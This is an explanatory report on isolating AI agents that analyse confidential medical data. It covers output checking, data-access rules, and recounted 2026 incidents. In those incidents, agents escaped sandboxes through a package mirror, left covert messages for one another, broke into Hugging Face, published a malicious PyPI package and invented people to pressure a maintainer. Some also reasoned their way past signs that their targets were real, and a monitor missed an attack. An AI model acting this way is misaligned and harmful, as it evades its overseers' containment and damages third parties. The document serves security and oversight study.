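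OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions in an artificial test, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead it and that it does not check for harm done inside the sandbox.

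If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Starting with the reviewer would gradually make it approve actions as carelessly as a user tired of prompts. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default in Claude Code, but still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves.

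### Activity that security software cannot see

Isolation can also make an agent harder to supervise. Many institutions run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies tried Cowork, their security teams found that this software showed the virtual machine as one large process and nothing that happened inside it. If a malicious package started searching the hospital's selected folders, the software might not raise its usual alert.

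Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as watching live. With a process sandbox, endpoint software can still detect individual programs, but not why the agent started them. OpenAI (2026) says its security team combines alerts from this software with Codex's logs, which record the user's request, the agent's actions, approval decisions and blocked connections. An AI system compares the alerts and logs, then reports to the team whether the event looks like expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something more serious.

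Codex exports these logs only if someone turns the feature on, so the hospital would have to turn it on before the first confidential analysis. The logs can include parts of the agent's output, and therefore patient data, so the hospital must protect them as carefully as the count table.

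## Research data that may not leave its institution, 2025 to 2026

A hospital can store the logs of an agent's work on site, but the harness still sends everything the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Even strict file rules, such as Claude Science's, limit which files the code can open but not where their contents go after the agent reads them. Much medical research data comes with binding conditions on who may receive it, and sending it to a model provider can break those conditions even if the provider never misuses it.

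### One patient's record

Suppose the gene-expression study has 40 patients, and the youngest, P017, is a 39-year-old woman who didn't respond to the drug. The file of patient groups has a line with her age, sex and a note from her doctor, and the count table has a column with her gene counts. When R loads the two files, her data is in the sandbox's memory and still inside the hospital.

The agent then prints the first few lines of each file to check their format. Patient P017's record is on the third line. The harness sends the output to the model provider and includes it in every later prompt, so if the analysis takes 50 more tool calls, the provider receives her record 50 more times. The hospital's contract with the provider determines how long the provider may keep these copies and which of its staff may read them.

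Her data can also get out in less obvious ways. An error message from R may include the value that caused the error. A plot of one gene's activity often has a dot for each patient, and the agent may send the image to the model to check the labels. DESeq2's results have one line per gene and don't mention individual patients, but when the model writes the report, it might add that it left out a 39-year-old woman with unusual counts. A reader who knows that she took part may recognise her.

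### Environments built for confidential data

Many institutions had already built secure research environments, often called trusted research environments in Britain, to handle a similar problem with human researchers. The data stays in one place, and approved researchers work on it through a remote desktop. Their code can't freely contact the internet, and somebody checks their results before release.

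The Finnish project FinnGen combines national health registers with people's genetic data. According to its *Red data users*, approval takes one to two months, and researchers must pass a security exam. Each then gets a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with R and Python. Researchers can copy text into this sandbox but not out of it. FinnGen treats taking a screenshot, or even writing down a participant's study number, as a severe breach of conduct.

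Software enters the sandbox through an internal package server. FinnGen's *Python packages* says that the server is not connected to the public internet and holds only packages that administrators have added. An agent that requested an invented package name would get an error, even if an attacker had registered the name publicly. The environment for the British study Genes & Health also has no internet access, and the study's *Software, modules, requesting installs* says that the Sanger Institute installs packages for all users.

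Taking results out of FinnGen's sandbox requires an approved research plan and a download request. According to FinnGen's *How to download results from your IVM*, a member of the data security team checks each file during office hours in Helsinki, which usually takes a few working days. The team rejects most binary files because it can't inspect them. This affects R users, who often save a finished analysis as a binary file. A saved DESeq2 analysis contains the whole count table along with the results.

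UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, adopted output checking late. At first it let approved researchers download data with names and other direct identifiers removed. It introduced a cloud platform in 2020 and made it the normal way to use the data in mid-2024. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked them for participants' records.

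In April 2026, UK Biobank participants' data appeared for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to approved research projects. In two cases, somebody not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases, people altered tables of participants' data and then exported them. It also believes that nobody bought the data, although its investigators had little opportunity to verify events independently.

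UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopping every analysis then running. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September, at first without downloads. UK Biobank's staff would then check results by hand, with limited capacity, until an automated system took over in early 2027. UK Biobank (2026) valued the tender for that system at about £2 million. The platform was reopening in stages by December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

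An agent also works under a registered researcher's account, so a platform that checks only the account will let the agent export whatever the researcher could. Training and contracts didn't prevent the exports in this incident, and an agent that misunderstands its task would be no better at following their rules.

### Checking a small table

An output checker looks for results that reveal something about one person. FinnGen's *Sandbox download requests* sets the usual minimum at five people for each group in a result. Suppose the hospital researcher wants to release this table under the same rule:

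| Age | Responded | Did not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–59 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 60 and over | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The table contains no names, but a colleague of P017 who knows that she took part and is 39 can tell from it that the drug didn't work for her. Replacing the 1 in the third column with "<5" doesn't help, because anyone can work it out from the column's total (17 − 9 − 7 = 1). Hiding the whole top row fails for the same reason. FinnGen therefore requires researchers to ensure that nobody can work out a hidden number from the totals or from other parts of the paper.

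The simplest solution is to merge the two younger groups. The new row, "Under 60", has 12 patients who responded and 10 who did not, so every number in the table is at least five. But if the researcher has already released the old row for ages 40–59, anyone can subtract it from the new one and recover P017. Each release would pass on its own, so the checker has to compare each new table with everything released earlier, which is harder when an agent can produce 50 versions of a table in an hour.

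FinnGen requires each dot in an ordinary scatter plot to be the average of at least five people, so a plot of one gene with a dot for each patient would fail. It makes an exception for principal component plots, which show whether samples cluster together and which DESeq2 users make routinely. Some of FinnGen's rules rely on judgement. For example, it permits the lowest and highest values in a group, although these often belong to single people. It recommends altering them slightly if other results could help identify someone.

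Checks work less well when a script hides data deliberately. A malicious script could encode a patient's record in the last digits of a column of results, and a person reading the table would notice nothing unusual. Limiting the number of digits and files reduces how much a script can hide.

Output checking also relies on researchers taking results out only occasionally. An agent that uses an external model sends unchecked output to the provider at every tool call. Checking each call by hand would make the agent too slow to be useful. At two working days per check, an analysis with 30 tool calls would take about three months.

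### Rules on generative AI

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) releases much human genomic data under controlled access, which means that only approved people may use it and they must follow binding conditions. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) says that entering such data into public generative AI tools breaks those conditions. The ban follows from an older rule that researchers may not share the data, or anything derived from it, with people or organisations not named in their application, unless NIH approves in writing.

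Researchers may train generative models on the data if NIH has approved that use. NIH counts the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), as derived data. Until NIH issues further guidance, researchers may share such a model only with other approved users and may not keep it when the project ends. They can apply to renew the project.

The NIH notice doesn't mention agents, but its ban clearly applies to an agent that runs on a public service and prints controlled-access data, because the data reaches the model in a prompt, just as if the researcher had pasted it there. It is less clear whether the ban covers a private model that the hospital uses under contract. NIH gives "third party tools" as its example of public tools, and a private provider is also a third party. Even if the model isn't public, the older rule still applies to the provider. The safest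 reading is that the hospital's contract isn't enough without NIH's written approval. NIH also doesn't say whether an agent's saved prompts are derived data that researchers must delete at the end of the project.

In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how to prevent leaks through AI tools. In December, NIH (2025) proposed common rules for controlled-access data. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers, the draft lists gene-expression data among the types that generally need controlled access. It would also make institutions responsible for protecting such data even outside controlled-access repositories. Under such a policy, the hospital might have to protect its own count table the same way it protects data from NIH.

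UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* supports the use of AI in general but forbids researchers to feed participants' individual data, directly or indirectly, into a publicly available generative model. This includes doing so by accident, for example by posting the data on GitHub. The policy doesn't mention agents or private models under contract. However, using a private model outside UK Biobank's platform would mean taking individual data off it, which UK Biobank prohibits.

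FinnGen's position follows from European data protection law. FinnGen's *Data Protection Training for Green Users* (2025) explains that participants' records remain personal data after FinnGen replaces names with study numbers, and that the numbers are personal data too. Handling either outside the sandbox is a data breach. This rule covers external AI models without having to mention them, and an agent could easily break it. In FinnGen's *Anaconda Python environment in the Sandbox*, the command for testing a database connection prints ten participants' study numbers. This is harmless when a researcher runs it inside the sandbox, but an agent using an external model would send those numbers to the model's provider.

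UK LLC, a British environment for data from long-running population studies, has the strictest of these rules. Its May 2026 policy lets researchers use AI methods but forbids them to bring in pre-trained models or take any model out. Researchers therefore cannot run a language model for an agent there, since training one from scratch is far beyond a research project's means. Adding AI to an approved project also requires a new application. UK LLC expects to relax the policy as the risks become better understood.

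National rules on where people use the data are also becoming stricter. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) applies to organisations that hold such data and receive government funding. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) lists secure environments and controls on international access among the main requirements. The controls on international access could matter for any institution whose model provider has its servers abroad.

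### Four ways to use an agent

An institution can run the model where the data is held, send the data to the model under contract, or limit which data the model can access. The table shows what the institution gives up under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What can still leak | What the analysis loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted inside the environment | Personal details in released results, and stored prompts that people on other projects can read | Access to models that companies offer only on their own servers |
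| External model under contract | Everything the agent reads, to the provider | Very little |
| External model that sees only column names and summaries | Identifying names, small groups, and differences between summaries | Checks that require looking at individual records |
| Agent that writes code on synthetic data | Real records that the synthetic data happens to reproduce | Early warning of problems that only the real data has |

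In P017, R connects to a model on a neighbouring machine inside the environment, and the hospital's usual output checks apply to anything that leaves the building. The model needs the same separation between projects as the data. If several projects share one model server and its logs, a researcher on one project might be able to read another project's patient data.

NIH's notice doesn't prevent a researcher from running a downloaded model on controlled-access data in an approved environment. Training the model further on the patients' records turns it into derived data, but prompting it doesn't, because prompting leaves its parameters unchanged. FinnGen's rules are less clear, because one criterion for new software in its *Sandbox IVM tool request handling policy* is that administrators can examine the source code. They can read the program that runs a model, but the model's parameters are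 billions of numbers that nobody can review in this way.

The quality of the analysis depends heavily on the size of the model. In separate tests of how often models invent package names, small local models did so far more often than a large open model, which came close to the commercial ones. This is only indirect evidence about statistical work, and an internal package server makes such mistakes mostly harmless. Still, it suggests that a hospital should pay for enough graphics cards to run a large model before concluding that local models aren't good enough.

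**An external model under contract.** A contract can forbid the provider to train on the prompts, require it to delete them quickly and limit which staff may read them. But the provider still receives P017's record, and a break-in or a court order could expose it while it is on the provider's servers. The sandbox must also allow connections to the provider's address, and the attacks on Claude's chat product and Cowork used such an address to upload data to someone else's account.

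The contract must cover the account the agent uses. Charles University gives researchers Biomni on its cluster but no shared access to a model, so each researcher must supply a personal API key from Anthropic or OpenAI. The university has its own gateway for language models, but Biomni can't yet use it. Terms a university negotiates for its own account may not apply to a researcher's personal account. A hospital could avoid this problem by blocking direct access to the provider and routing requests through a gateway that adds the hospital's key.

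This arrangement suits data that the hospital controls and may lawfully share with a contractor, but it works badly for data from other organizations. FinnGen would treat a transfer it had not agreed to as a breach, and NIH would probably have to approve the provider.

The model receives only column names and summaries of the data. The agent writes R code, software runs it on the real data, and a filter returns only permitted output. This filter must be outside the agent's control.

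Even column names can be confidential. Each column of the count table is a patient's sample, so the column names amount to a list of patients. Under FinnGen's rules, study numbers used as column names would be personal data. The filter has to replace them with meaningless labels and translate them back when the code runs. It also has to treat the distinct values in a text column as data, because what looks like a summary of the column could be a list of every doctor's note in the file.

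Several summaries together can reveal information about one person. Suppose an agent reports that the 40 patients have an average age of 58.5 years, then drops one sample with unusual counts and reports that the other 39 average 59. The excluded patient's age is the difference between the two totals, (40 × 58.5) − (39 × 59) = 2,340 − 2,301 = 39 years. Both groups are far above a minimum size of five, and repeating an analysis without an outlier is good practice. A filter can prevent this by checking requests against earlier answers, rounding more coarsely or adding small random errors, but each of these makes the summaries less useful.

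Limiting what the agent can see harms the analysis most when the data is messy. The agent can see that a column has two groups of 23 and 17 patients, but not that somebody swapped the labels of two samples. It also can't read the note explaining that a sample was left at room temperature overnight. However, hiding the notes prevents the agent from following any malicious instructions in them.

Fixed tools make the filter easier to build. FinnGen already automatically releases the results of one of its own tools, which compares genetic variants between people with and without a disease. Those results always have the same form. A hospital could do the same with a DESeq2 tool that returns only a table of genes and does not run on groups that are too small. For free-form code, the filter has to handle any output that R can print, including error messages, so it should block whatever it doesn't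 recognise.

The agent can develop code on synthetic data, outside the environment that holds the real data. The synthetic data set has the same columns and formats as the real one. The researcher reads the finished script, copies it into the environment and runs it on the real data, and the results go through the usual check. This fits FinnGen's rule that text may enter the sandbox but not leave it. It also avoids most questions about AI rules, because the model never receives real patient data.

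How much can leak depends on how the institution makes the synthetic data. Data made only from the column descriptions can't reveal a patient. DESeq2 has a function that generates random example counts. A generator trained on the real patients produces more realistic data, but it may reproduce unusual patients such as P017 almost exactly. UK Biobank bars researchers from giving others a trained model that can generate individual records equivalent to the originals, "actual or synthetic". NIH's notice also bars researchers from giving such a generator to people without approval, but doesn't say whether they may share the synthetic records it produces.

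Simple invented data leaves out the problems that make real analysis difficult. A script may run outside the hospital and then fail inside because the hospital wrote "unknown" in the age column or processed half the samples on a different day. If the error message quotes a patient's record, the researcher can't paste it back to the agent. She has to describe the problem in her own words, have the agent add it to the invented data and revise the script, and then carry the new script in. A script that runs without an error but gives a wrong answer is worse, because she has no sign that it needs fixing.

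The script also needs to be checked before it enters the environment. UK Biobank says in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* that its platform will control uploads from untrusted sources as well as downloads. Code from an outside agent may contain a hostile instruction picked up from a web page, and once inside the environment it runs with access to every record the researcher may use.

An institution can combine the last arrangement with the first by having a strong external model write the analysis on invented data and a weaker model inside the environment adapt it to the real files. The weaker model may read error messages and patients' notes freely. The researcher should save the script before and after these repairs and compare the two, since the weaker model could remove an error by dropping the patients whose records caused it.

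## The containment failures disclosed in July and August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents got out of OpenAI's research sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They got out through the internal server that the sandboxes installed packages from, which could reach the internet to fetch new ones. FinnGen's sandboxes also get their software from an internal server, but that server has no connection to the public internet. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also entered real organisations' systems, through a connection left open by mistake.

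Both companies were testing how well their models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. But the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during more ordinary work, including a task that needed a protein database.

### OpenAI's package mirror

OpenAI gave each agent a container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these containers were not supposed to contact public registries. Instead, they used Artifactory, a package mirror made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Some agents could also read web pages through a separate, controlled service.

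Because the mirror had internet access, a flaw in it could give the sandboxes that access too. Many sandboxes also shared one set of credentials for the mirror, which let agents write files as well as download them. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but any of them could find a file that another had left in the mirror.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't do the task as intended. The agent tried to get the files through the mirror and failed, but it left a file there.

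On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, a third agent needed the same file. This one could read the web, and when its searches failed, it tried a publicly exposed Hugging Face access token. Other agents began finding the notes and adding their own, using the mirror as a message board.

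By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the mirror. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access around that time. But the leaders who handled a later alert did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the mirror. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages, but advised that the test could continue.

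On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the mirror unavailable. Staff investigated, found that somebody had taken it over, and shut it down. They removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the server. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July through a different flaw. The repair had fixed one fault in the mirror but kept the arrangement that made any such fault dangerous. The message board also returned, although the shared credentials were gone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), explains that agents could leave messages using only the access they needed to install packages. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They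 spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately escaped their containers and took control of the host virtual machine. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead. Agents had used the same route in May without leaving their containers.

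The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

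Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realised this on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

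### How a broken task becomes a security failure

In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. Some of the flaws can't be used for an attack, and the test's developers couldn't always tell which ones in advance. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

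Some of the 198 tasks may be merely very hard. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work longer. Still, the most likely explanation for such a large difference is that these agents had run out of legitimate things to try.

An agent usually stops once it has finished its task. If the task is impossible, an agent trained to persist runs out of permitted approaches and starts probing its environment, such as the package server, nearby machines or the program that scores its work. A test may run thousands of agents, and containment fails if one of them finds a way out. If the agents share a message board, that agent can tell the others what it found.

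Training can strengthen an agent's habit of probing its environment. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator rights, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Faulty tasks had therefore rewarded such probing before ExploitGym gave the agents a strong reason to use it.

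The attack did not improve the agents' scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a general way to produce the flags within hours of setting up the July message board. But the agents had read that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they obtained a flag, which it did not, and they kept looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

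Tasks in scientific environments often break by accident. If the hospital's agent is supposed to align sequences but the reference genome is missing, it is in much the same position as the agent that needed the protein file. Checking in advance that the files and packages are there is therefore a security measure as well as a convenience. Giving the agent an accepted way to report that it can't finish also improves security.

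### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. All six used test environments from an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

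The boundary was missing here, whereas the agents at OpenAI had to break through one. Neither company had properly checked that it was in place. The models had been told to attack a target but not which systems were off limits, and they used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second test, Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of a fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the third incident, an unreleased research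 model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic later reran parts of the recordings with altered evidence to see what would have changed the models' behaviour.

| Model | Response during the incident | Result of the later reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real and continued the attack | Attacked less often after hints that nobody had authorised it |
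| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Stopped trying to publish on the real PyPI only when told outright that the connection was live |
| Unreleased research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |

In July, Anthropic emphasised that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, and called this a reason for cautious optimism. The reruns considerably weaken that conclusion because they suggest the model stopped partly by luck.

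### Did the containment fail, or the models?

In its first account, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended). The models had received false information about their environment, and realistic targets are normal in such tests. If the connection had been closed, none of the organisations would have been harmed.

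Anthropic revised this reading in a later alignment assessment, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the PyPI run without the surrounding conversation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it was, but didn't significantly change what it did.

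In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether a reminder would help by inserting a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three steps earlier. An instruction given at the start of an analysis that takes hundreds of steps may therefore have much less effect by the time it is most needed.

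Anthropic also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that a program had picked out, so the search could have missed less obvious cases.

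The OpenAI records also point to a fault in the models. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Others saw the same message board and refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, but went ahead after an unknown agent posted a message telling it to go, which it treated as permission.

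OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. With these in place, attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. That is reassuring for people who use ordinary products, but the model's behaviour depends heavily on its set-up, so a laboratory that builds its own harness can't assume it will get the same benefit.

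Both the containment and the models failed, but an operator can do far more about the containment. A closed network would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of the models' reasoning. Better training matters most where a boundary has an unknown gap or the agent needs internet access. Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the PyPI task, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too often for an operator to leave a connection open and rely on the model.

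### Incidents at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately left internet access on. Its report, *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

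In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. This was not a sandbox escape, because no agent tried to break out of the institute's virtual machines. The machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems but could not protect strangers whom the agents were able to contact.

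Broken tasks can explain only some of the institute's cases. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it lists this omission among the causes.

Irregular's mistake affected more than one customer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment, again because a fictional target had the same name. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by Meta's testing partner. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed some of the company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model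 Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. CyberInsider's *Meta says AI model hacked third party company during cyber testing* notes that Irregular told Reuters this was the same fault and not a sandbox escape.

In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Willison (2026) points out that Google had known since July. It had decided not to publish the cases because Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company. When several developers use the same testing company, one wrong setting can expose all of them, and each may assume that another developer has checked it.

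The research firm Frontier Security reported on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that the model escaped a test sandbox that the UK institute had developed. The sandbox was misconfigured, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say*. Kimi did not attack anyone outside the test, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. A benchmark published in March 2026 had already shown that language models could break out of containers with known weaknesses.

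More cases from OpenAI emerged in the autumn. Willison describes agents that had permission to read the web for a research task, found that they could also edit public wikis, and spent weeks exchanging messages there. The Wikimedia Foundation later found edits by OpenAI agents on its own sites. As with the package mirror, the agents sent information through a service meant for fetching it.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, sees a wider danger in the OpenAI message board, where agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions. Email or shared documents could serve the same purpose. The shared network file system that Biomni Lab's sandboxes use could too. If an agent in one of six sandboxes reads a data file with a hidden prompt injection, it could write the instruction into a results file that agents in the other five will read.

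### The redesigned sandboxes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, cut off outbound access from its research containers and required all of that work to run in microVMs. It then removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. Its longer-term design assumes that any single part may fail:

- High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two independent sets of network rules apply, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it.
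- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- High-risk work may not reach the internet indirectly through another service, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web content for specific tasks.

A microVM should make it harder for an agent to take over the machine it runs on. A microVM alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agent could still have sent the same requests to the mirror. It also does not protect the mirror, where agents used a known Linux flaw on 19 July to break out of one of the containers. Supporting services therefore need strong isolation as much as the sandboxes do.

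The two sets of network rules help if an agent takes over the machine that enforces one of them. But if both allow traffic to a mirror that can contact the whole internet, an agent can still reach the internet through the mirror. Restricting the supporting services therefore best addresses the original failure. The hospital would already have this protection if it used a read-only mirror without an internet connection.

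OpenAI also now requires staff to pause work after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the hacking test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI is building tools to stop every run of a particular test at once, and eventually to stop runs automatically if nobody responds. Responding quickly matters because the agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

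The alerts come partly from a second model that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring may do less well on future incidents, because OpenAI improved it with knowledge of this one. When Anthropic tested a similar monitor on the PyPI run, the monitor missed the attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. The reviewer in Claude Code avoids this problem because it doesn't read the agent's explanations, but it would still have blocked only two of Anthropic's first three incidents. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

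Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. Before each evaluation, the tester must verify these restrictions. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that every task has a solution.

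Instructions to the model must state which systems are in scope and must set limits as orders instead of descriptions. If somebody misconfigures the network, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat a real website as part of the exercise. The effect of Anthropic's reminders faded, which suggests that better wording will help but can't replace a closed connection.

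The hospital can use the easiest of these measures without running any hacking tests. Before it mounts patient data, it can run a short script inside the sandbox that tries to contact an outside address, write to the package mirror and read another project's files. All three attempts should fail. The hospital should repeat the check after every change to the network or the mirror, because the change may have removed a restriction.

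### Official responses

US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive two days after the company confirmed its incident. She questioned whether Meta's containment and live monitoring were adequate, and asked how the company decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test (Blunt Rochester, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, faced questions at Australia's parliament about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to a report that Willison quotes, Kwon said OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if its models reach the internet in ways they should not.

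The companies have also let outsiders examine some of their records. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand complete transcripts, but could remove non-public information from their published report. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The UK institute plans an independent review with METR and has started checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

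## Whether contained agents produce correct analyses, 2025 to 2026

An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still produce a wrong analysis. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent calculated the water balance of large river basins. It drew a polished figure with values within a few per cent of the correct ones, but it had ignored how much of each grid cell is land, and no error message appeared. The agent had all the information it needed to account for this, but nothing required it to do so.

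No isolation method can detect this kind of mistake. But some wrong results start with a fault in the environment, such as a missing package or too little memory, and the sandbox's builder can prevent many of these faults.

### Errors and silent faults

The table gives examples from the hospital's study of 40 patients.

| Fault | How it can produce an error | How it can pass silently |
|---|---|---|
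| Different package version | The script calls a function that this version lacks | A default setting has changed, so the same script gives different numbers |
| Too little memory | The kernel kills R, and the shell reports it | A script that aligns 40 patients' files skips the one that failed |
| Time limit | The harness stops the command and tells the model | A half-written file stays on the disk, and the next step reads it |
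| Lost session variables | R reports that the count table does not exist | The agent reloads the table but forgets that it had excluded a sample |
| Blocked download | The script reports a failed connection | The agent uses other data, or invents some |

A changed default produces no warning, which is a good reason to pin versions. The other four faults usually produce an error at first, but become silent when a script ignores the error or the agent works around it.

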